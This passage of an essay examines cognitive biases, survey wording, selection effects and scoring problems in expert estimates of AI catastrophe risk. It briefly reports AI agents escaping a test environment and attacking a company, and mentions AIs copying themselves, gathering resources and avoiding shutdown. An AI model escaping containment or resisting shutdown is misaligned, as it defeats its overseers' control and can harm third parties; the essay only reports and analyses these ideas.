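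Hinton's argument against assuming a risk of only 1% has the same form as Ed's, but whether it fails in the same way depends on what else is known. Most frightening events that a person could name will not happen, so ignorance about one of them is no reason to give it a 5% chance. Ed had no reason to expect an eruption, whereas people who worry about AI offer specific reasons to expect trouble, such as the lack of a plan for controlling a superintelligence. For someone who finds these reasons weak, 10% is probably too high, as Ed's 5% was. Someone who finds them strong can base an estimate of 10% on them, and they support it better than humility does.

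### Availability

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published experiments in which students and members of an American civic organisation estimated how many people died of various causes. The participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought that murder was more common than suicide, when the reverse was true. Accidents and murders make the news far more often than heart attacks.

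There is some evidence of this in professionals, though less than for overconfidence. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2010) had 36 hospital doctors in training look over a set of cases and then quickly diagnose new ones. Half of the new cases resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. The second-year doctors did worse on the look-alikes, apparently because the earlier diagnosis came to mind. The first-year doctors, who had fewer cases to be reminded of, did not show the effect.

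Yudkowsky expected availability bias to make people underrate the risk of extinction, because nobody remembers one. He cited research showing that people who live on flood plains tend to prepare for floods as bad as the ones they remember but not for worse ones. titotal points out that the bias could also make people overrate the risk, since most people have seen a film about a killer AI.

AI experts have real incidents to remember as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Experts should update on an event like this, but availability could make them update more than the evidence warrants. One way to check is to ask whether the same facts would have changed an expert's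 estimate as much if they had appeared as one line in a table of thousands of uneventful tests. No experiment has separated these effects for AI catastrophe, so the direction of the error is unknown. People who have never thought about the subject may well estimate the risk too low, and those who work on it every day may well estimate it too high.

### Anchoring

People's estimates can shift towards a number they have just heard, even if it is obviously irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration in 1974. In front of each participant, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.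 This 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked property agents to value a real house in their own market. The agents visited the house and received a thick packet of information about it, in which only the asking price differed between groups. About 41% of the difference in asking price carried over into the agents' valuations, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of property. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while the agents denied it. Expertise hardly reduced the effect, and it seems to have made people less aware of it.

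P(doom) figures circulate constantly, so an expert will rarely give one without having heard several. If anchoring worked as strongly here as it did on the property agents, an expert who had just heard 1% and an otherwise identical colleague who had just heard 20% would give answers about eight percentage points apart. Anchoring can pull an estimate up or down, but the most publicized examples, from Hubinger's 10% to Yampolskiy's near-certainty, are high, which suggests an upward pull in the present debate. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania, and calls that an absurdly high number.

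Anchoring is very hard to identify in a particular case. Hinton looked like a clear example when he accepted the BBC interviewer's figure of 10% without claiming to have any method for estimating the risk. But his own figure had long been 10% to 20%, so he might have given the same answer if the interviewer hadn't suggested a number.

### Detailed stories and long lists

Adding a detail to a story makes it less probable, because the detail might be false, but often makes it sound more probable. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and tested for it among professional forecasters at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would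 suspend relations that year. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the second scenario includes the suspension. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and people seem to have judged how coherent the story was. Scenarios of AI catastrophe are easy to judge in the same way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says that it is "very easy for me to imagine" a smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. He does not give a probability, and an event that is easy to imagine can still be very unlikely. His story also leaves out practical details. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies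 in the same article that the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right, and that the whole attempt fails if one is wrong.

This pushes an estimate up when an expert has a particular story in mind, but it can also push one down. Yudkowsky observed that extinction within a century is a *disjunctive* event, meaning it happens if any one of many things happens, including things nobody has thought of. People tend to underestimate the probability of such events. Someone who concludes from Xing's objections that AI is harmless has rejected only one route, viruses, and has not answered Hinton's claim that there are "countless other ways". How much the overall probability should fall depends on how much of it rested on viruses.

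The usual remedy for the conjunction fallacy is to break a story into steps and multiply their probabilities, but this can make the estimate too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%, but Trump won. Silver's most likely mistake was failing to raise Trump's chances at the later stages to reflect his having cleared the earlier ones. Similarly, an expert who lists six things that must go wrong for an AI catastrophe may forget that if the first three go wrong, the rest become more likely.

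Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call *unpacking*, tends to raise people's estimates of its total probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which cover the same deaths, and these added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. People give too little weight to causes they don't think of, including those missing from a fault tree they are reading.

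Doctors are prone to this too. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) gave physicians the same description of a hospital patient and split them into four groups, each of which estimated the probability of one outcome: the patient dies during this stay, dies within a year of leaving, lives for between one and ten years, or lives longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the four average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

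For AI catastrophe, the direction of the effect depends on what the expert unpacks. The invented example in the previous section listed three threats and came to 7.7%, and most people who added a fourth and a fifth would reach a higher total. But an expert can also unpack the ways humanity might survive. Progress could stall before anyone builds a superintelligence, governments could forbid it, engineers could solve the control problem, or the AI could turn out to have no wish to harm anyone. An expert who worked through that list would probably give a lower estimate. Tonn and Stiefel's extinction-scenario procedure covers only ways in which humanity might die out, so it probably biases estimates upwards, while a holistic answer to "Will AI kill everyone?" may be biased downwards. Working through both lists and comparing the results takes little effort and at least shows how large the effect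 is for that person.

### Confirmation bias

People look for evidence that fits what they already believe, and they accept it more readily than evidence that doesn't. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fit the rule, which was "ascending numbers". Most students formed a narrower theory, such as "numbers that go up by two", and kept proposing triples that agreed with it. Only six announced the right rule at their first attempt.

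Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, and had them all read two studies of whether it deterred murder, one supporting each side. Each group thought the study that agreed with it was better done, and after reading the same mixed evidence, the participants reported that their views had moved further apart. Michael Mahoney (1977) found a similar effect among scientists when he asked 75 journal reviewers to assess versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical outlook.

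Confirmation bias pushes an estimate away from the middle, towards whichever side the expert started on. The odds calculation from the previous section shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a worried expert starts at 30% and a sceptic at 2%, and both read two findings, one that should double the odds of catastrophe and one that should halve them. The findings cancel out, so neither expert should move. But the worried expert discounts the reassuring finding and multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5, while the sceptic discounts the alarming one and multiplies by 1.25 instead of 2. After one such pair, they are at about 41% and 1.3%. After five, they are at about 82% and 0.2%.

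The gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun could have grown in this way, or one of them could be right. Showing that an expert is prone to a bias does not show that their estimate is wrong. Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases tend to find them in their opponents, and so use that knowledge to defend what they already thought.

### Percentages and odds

The format in which people are asked to answer can matter as much as the errors in thinking described so far. The most striking evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk for experts and practised forecasters, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

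In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" instead. They also saw ten examples of known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn American becoming president (1 in 10 million). The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction by AI, to 1 in 30 million. The institute's report compares the figures for the same risk, but some retellings, including titotal's, compare the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

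titotal puts the drop down to anchoring, which could act in both versions of the question. Examples such as lightning draw people towards tiny numbers. A request for a percentage draws them towards numbers between 1 and 100, since hardly anyone uses a figure like 0.00001% in daily life. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An effect this large is possible because a probability has no natural floor. A person who guesses the population of Tanzania knows that it lies somewhere between ten thousand and a billion or so, but an event can always be ten times less likely than the last figure someone mentioned.

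The graduates' odds-format estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes combined is implausibly low. Ord's *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in a million per century from asteroids and comets alone, which are among the smallest threats. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be. But the ratio between the two risks was similar in both formats, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in one and 50% in the other. The graduates seem to have had some opinion about how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but almost none about the absolute size of any of those risks.

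This result comes from members of the public. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably affected the tournament's own participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and the practised forecasters were used to converting between percentages and odds. That is a reasonable prediction, but the property agents were affected even though they also had considered views about house prices.

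### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

For experts on AI, the best evidence about the effects of question wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group kept almost all the questions the same between rounds. It asked about extinction in three different wordings, each put to a separate group of respondents. The figures for 2023 are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

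| Survey and wording | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023: the same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| 2023: human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| December 2024: all three wordings together | 1,489 | 18.2% | 10% |

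The question about losing control describes a narrower event than the one above it, since AI could also cause extinction while doing exactly what someone told it to do. Its probability should therefore be lower, but the median answer was twice as high. The AI researchers showed the same pattern as participants at the 1982 forecasting congress, who judged an outcome more likely when the question named a cause. The respondents did not contradict themselves individually, because each saw only one version of the question.

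A doubling of the median can exaggerate how far opinion has shifted. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump between 5% and 10%. In 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least 10% varied from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording of the question, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. On the question without a deadline, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more. If a few dozen of them had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

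The effect is much larger for questions about dates, and any estimate with a deadline depends on them. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median dates were more than 69 years apart, according to the review of expert surveys in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the end of 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Portfolio gives 2042 for the tasks and 2098 for the occupations, and reports that AI Impacts' own researchers are not sure why they differ. Someone who thinks that an AI this capable would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that it has an even chance of arriving by the median date, should give about a 10% chance of catastrophe from an AI that arrives by then. That date would be 2042 if they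 think in terms of tasks and 2098 if they think in terms of occupations.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Researchers respond differently when the question leaves the subject open. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the survey's estimates, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something they think is certain. But the comparison shows that many of the researchers who gave a percentage would not have raised the subject themselves, and these are the people whose answers the wording is most likely to influence.

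The answer format may also affect people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' question, offered ranges such as 40–60% as answers, and added the condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference, including the answer ranges, the new condition, the two years between the surveys and the audience's unusual interest in the risk, but it cannot separate their effects.

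The AI researchers' estimates differ much more between people than between wordings of the question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for December 2024: a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. The middle half of the researchers therefore spans a factor of 25, while changing the wording moved the median by a factor of two. Experts may still be prone to the effect that moved the college graduates' estimates by a factor of 600,000. AI Impacts varied the description of the catastrophe, but all three versions asked for an ordinary probability and none gave examples of very rare events, so the researchers have not yet had to compare an estimate such as 1 in 10 with odds such as 1 in 300,000.

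## Errors that come from who is asked, shared sources and incentives

Even if experts avoided all of these biases, their estimates could still mislead the public, because the experts people hear from are not a random sample of those who understand the subject. Many have also read the same arguments, and some have reasons to state a higher or lower figure than they believe.

### Who becomes an expert

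Few people have all the skills needed to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. People who build AI systems know what those systems can do and how fast they are improving. Safety researchers have studied how a more capable system might go wrong, and practised forecasters know how to assign probabilities to uncertain events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's future.

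Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with certain ideas. Of these, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The safety researchers knew these ideas better but were less familiar with some of the harder machine learning concepts, so people described as "AI experts" can differ in what they know.

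People also choose a field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed graduates estimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Half say 2% and half say 20%, so their average is 11%. If 10% of the more worried half go into safety research but only 1% of the others do, the field gains 50 people who say 20% and 5 who say 2%. The average among these 55 people is about 18% and the median is 20%, although nobody has changed their mind.

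The best data on this effect come from predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, rather than from estimates of the risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares past predictions and finds that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Optimists may be more likely to enter the subfield, but AGI researchers may also be close enough to the work to see something that others have missed, so AI Impacts treats two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias. A comment under *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the problem with that of philosophers of religion. Most of them are theists, but one cannot infer from this that most philosophers are, or tell whether studying the arguments made them believe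 or whether believers chose to study the arguments.

The sample of opinions also depends on which experts choose to speak. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050 and expect advanced AI in ten different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others may leave it out, so a reader who collects predictions from the books may find only early dates. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% has less reason to write about it than someone who puts it at 20%.

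Selection can lower estimates too. Forecasters who come to think the risk is large may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety, so those who remain would be less worried. Asking a much wider group helps with both problems, which is the main advantage of the AI Impacts surveys. When the survey team checked for participation bias, they found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can't show whether worried researchers within each group were more likely to reply, because nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said. Scientific American reports that some AI researchers suspected an alarmist bias, and that part of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, which promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. The funding is a possible motive for bias, but not evidence that the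 answers were wrong.

### Ten estimates from one source

When several experts give similar figures, they seem to confirm one another. How much they do depends on whether they could all have gone wrong for the same reason. Suppose *n* experts each make an error with variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error in the experts' average then has variance

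σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The variance of the experts' average error is σ²/*n* if ρ is 0, so every additional expert helps, but it stays at σ² if ρ is 1, so ten experts are no better than one. In general, *n* experts do as well as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
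| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose ten experts each give odds of catastrophe that are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The geometric mean of their odds will typically be wrong by a factor of about two if their errors are independent, and by a factor of about eight if the correlation between their errors is 0.8.

Experts can agree closely and still share an error. A shared error moves all their estimates together, so the variance among the estimates reflects only the errors they don't share. On average, this variance is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of each expert's error and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. Ten estimates close to 10% could mean that the experts are accurate or that they all relied on the same mistaken argument.

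titotal describes how this could happen. A prominent thinker writes a report on a new threat and puts the risk at 5%. A few others read it and settle near 5% themselves, and then everyone else sees that many clever people say about 5% and adopts it as the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. This is a hypothetical case, but the field of existential risk does have a small common literature. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, counted 1,046 citations of two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that supply the standard definitions of existential risk, against 24 for one of the few papers to propose a different framework. They also describe a field with few large funders. By the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy had made $196 million worth of grants for potential risks from AI, though not all of this concerned existential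 risk.

Citations and grants show that experts share sources, but not that they share errors. Astronomers who use the same tables all predict the same eclipse correctly, and earlier eclipses have shown that the tables work. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record, so nobody can calculate ρ, the correlation between experts' errors. AI researchers' answers to the AI Impacts surveys vary too much for everyone to have copied one number. The correlation is probably higher among people who work together and read each other's estimates, such as safety researchers, and a list of well-known P(doom) figures often includes several such people.

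### Reasons to say a different number

Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe to make their technology sound valuable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts of when AGI will arrive, says company leaders want to "hype their own work" and raise money. The review doesn't dismiss their forecasts, because they also know the most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

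Jacob Coxon, Hubinger's colleague who resigned in September 2026, rejected the accusation. According to International Business Times, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is fairly good evidence that he meant it, since people don't usually promote a company by quitting and accusing it of gambling with their lives. It is not evidence that he is right about the risk, and it is only weak evidence about the motives of those who stayed.

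Companies also have commercial reasons to play the risk down, because fear could drive away customers and lead governments to regulate. Huang, who estimated the risk at zero, sells the chips that AI depends on. Coxon, a former employee, alleged that executives soften their language in the press and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't fit Amodei very well, since his public estimate is 25%.

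It is hard to tell from outside how a financial interest affects someone's estimate. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. If commercial interest were the main cause of scepticism, we would expect academics to score much lower than they did. Safety researchers may have a motive of their own, since, as titotal points out, it is more flattering to believe you are saving humanity than fixing technical problems in software. But their low score could also come from selection or from knowing more about the risk, and the survey included at most about ten of them.

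Staff who resign before speaking publicly are another selected sample, since an employee who leaves for a better salary and thinks the risk is negligible seldom makes the news. Hubinger's post shows that at least one senior employee could state an estimate above 10% and keep his job, although he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, another colleague, claimed that Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried, but he gave no figures. If he is right, the reason might be that senior staff see more or that worried staff are more likely to stay.

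The effect of reputation is the least documented. Extinction would leave no one to criticise an expert who had put the risk too low, and an expert who says 10% within a decade can point out, if ten years pass without extinction, that survival was always the likelier result. The penalties therefore come mostly from colleagues, to whom an estimate may look complacent if it is far below their own or hysterical if it is far above. Changing a well-known figure also invites questions about why the old one was wrong. Hinton's unchanging 10% to 20% could reflect reluctance to revise a number, but he may also never have meant it as a precise estimate.

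### Field's survey: does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the work. Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

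People who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the "tool" view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

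The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who think the risks are overstated have less reason to read about them. Field also ran a more direct test. Each participant read one of four short passages, then rated the same nine statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading also gives people much less knowledge than being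 familiar with a field.

The respondents were also less divided than the two clusters suggest. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer and more demanding test, held in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers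 who knew the subject. The organisers found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

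| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so some of this small convergence had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

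Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put a 30% chance on a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

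Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That might reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that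 participants would take this as a sign of important new evidence.

Small changes of opinion are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which people who disagree about the year 2100 cannot do.

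The final medians of 0.12% and 20% still differ by a factor of about 167, so at least one must differ from the best estimate the available evidence supports by a factor of about 13 or more. At least one group therefore made a very large error, even though its members were intelligent, well informed and willing to spend weeks on the question. We can't tell from the disagreement which group made this error, and the other may have judged the risk well. The gap also exaggerates how much informed people disagree, because the organisers chose participants from opposite ends of the range. If the members of each group shared the same starting assumption, their errors were probably correlated, and the 22 estimates may be worth little more than two independent ones.

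## Whether individual estimates can be checked

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are much harder to check against outcomes than weather forecasts or bookmakers' odds. Weather forecasters and bookmakers also disagree with one another, but everyone can soon see whose estimate was closer. If the catastrophe in question is extinction, people can only ever observe that it has not happened, because nobody would be left to observe it if it had.

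### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasters usually grade a probability with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast *p* of a yes-or-no event, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is *q*, the average score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by stating a number they don't believe.

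That guarantee holds on average, over many forecasts. It is of little use for comparing an expert who gives a 1% chance of extinction within a decade with one who gives 10%, because there is only one event to score.

| Forecast | Score if there is no extinction | Score if there is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If humanity survives, an expert who estimated the risk at 1% will score better than one who gave a higher estimate, whatever the true risk was. Even if the true risk was 10%, this would happen nine times out of ten, and in the remaining case no one would be alive to score the estimates.

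Comparing the experts with Bayes' theorem is fairer to the second, but ten years of survival is only weak evidence for the first. The first expert gave survival a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by about 52% to 48%. If both experts repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take more than 300 years of survival for the ratio to reach 20 to 1.

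Survival is a much better test of very high estimates. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour a person who had said 10% for the decade over one who had said 90%, by nine to one. But this test is little help with the highest estimates quoted earlier, because Kokotajlo gave no deadline for his 70–80% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% covers a hundred years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they stress that these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method. They limit their criticism to estimates of existential risk from AI and say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. The alternative to scoring a forecast is to look for reasons to trust the person who made it.

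### When experience makes an expert reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions seemed to work, such as fire commanders. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

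Fire commanders meet both conditions because they have seen many fires and learned within minutes how each one developed. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. He and Klein doubted that anyone could develop reliable intuitions about long-range political events, because the environment is too irregular. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

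Forecasting AI catastrophe fails the feedback condition, because no expert has seen one happen or had a prediction of one confirmed. It also does poorly on regularity, because the systems experts study change within months and the danger that worries them most comes from systems that don't exist yet.

AI experts' intuitions can still be useful. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An engineer who has done hundreds of training runs probably has a good sense of whether the next one will work, and a security specialist may be good at guessing where a test environment will leak. Both get prompt feedback on these judgements, but not on the step from them to an estimate such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooke's calibration questions don't test that step either.

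### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts predict events whose outcomes can be checked. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The forecasts covered topics such as elections, wars and economic growth, mostly one to ten years ahead.

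Events the experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. They forecast no better than well-read people from other fields, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Tetlock found that the worst forecasters, whom he called hedgehogs, tended to explain everything with one big idea, while the better ones, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources and changed their minds more readily.

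Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they named the top 2% of their thousands of volunteers superforecasters, and about 70% of these kept their place the following year, far more than luck would explain. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

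Some people are measurably better at forecasting, and part of that skill lasts. But 300 days is only about 1% of the time between 2022 and 2100, and evidence on forecasts over decades is scarce. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with some slow-moving questions, though the nuclear specialists had several earlier cases to learn from.

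### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine the two kinds of skill in its 2022 tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. The experts included specialists in each subject and people who study existential risk in general.

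Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team could read another team's arguments and revise its forecasts. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded them for predicting correctly. The reasoning is that the others are careful and presumably looking for the truth, so the best way to predict their conclusions is to look for it too. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because if most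 participants shared an error, the method would reward anyone who predicted it.

Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary written with the institute. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

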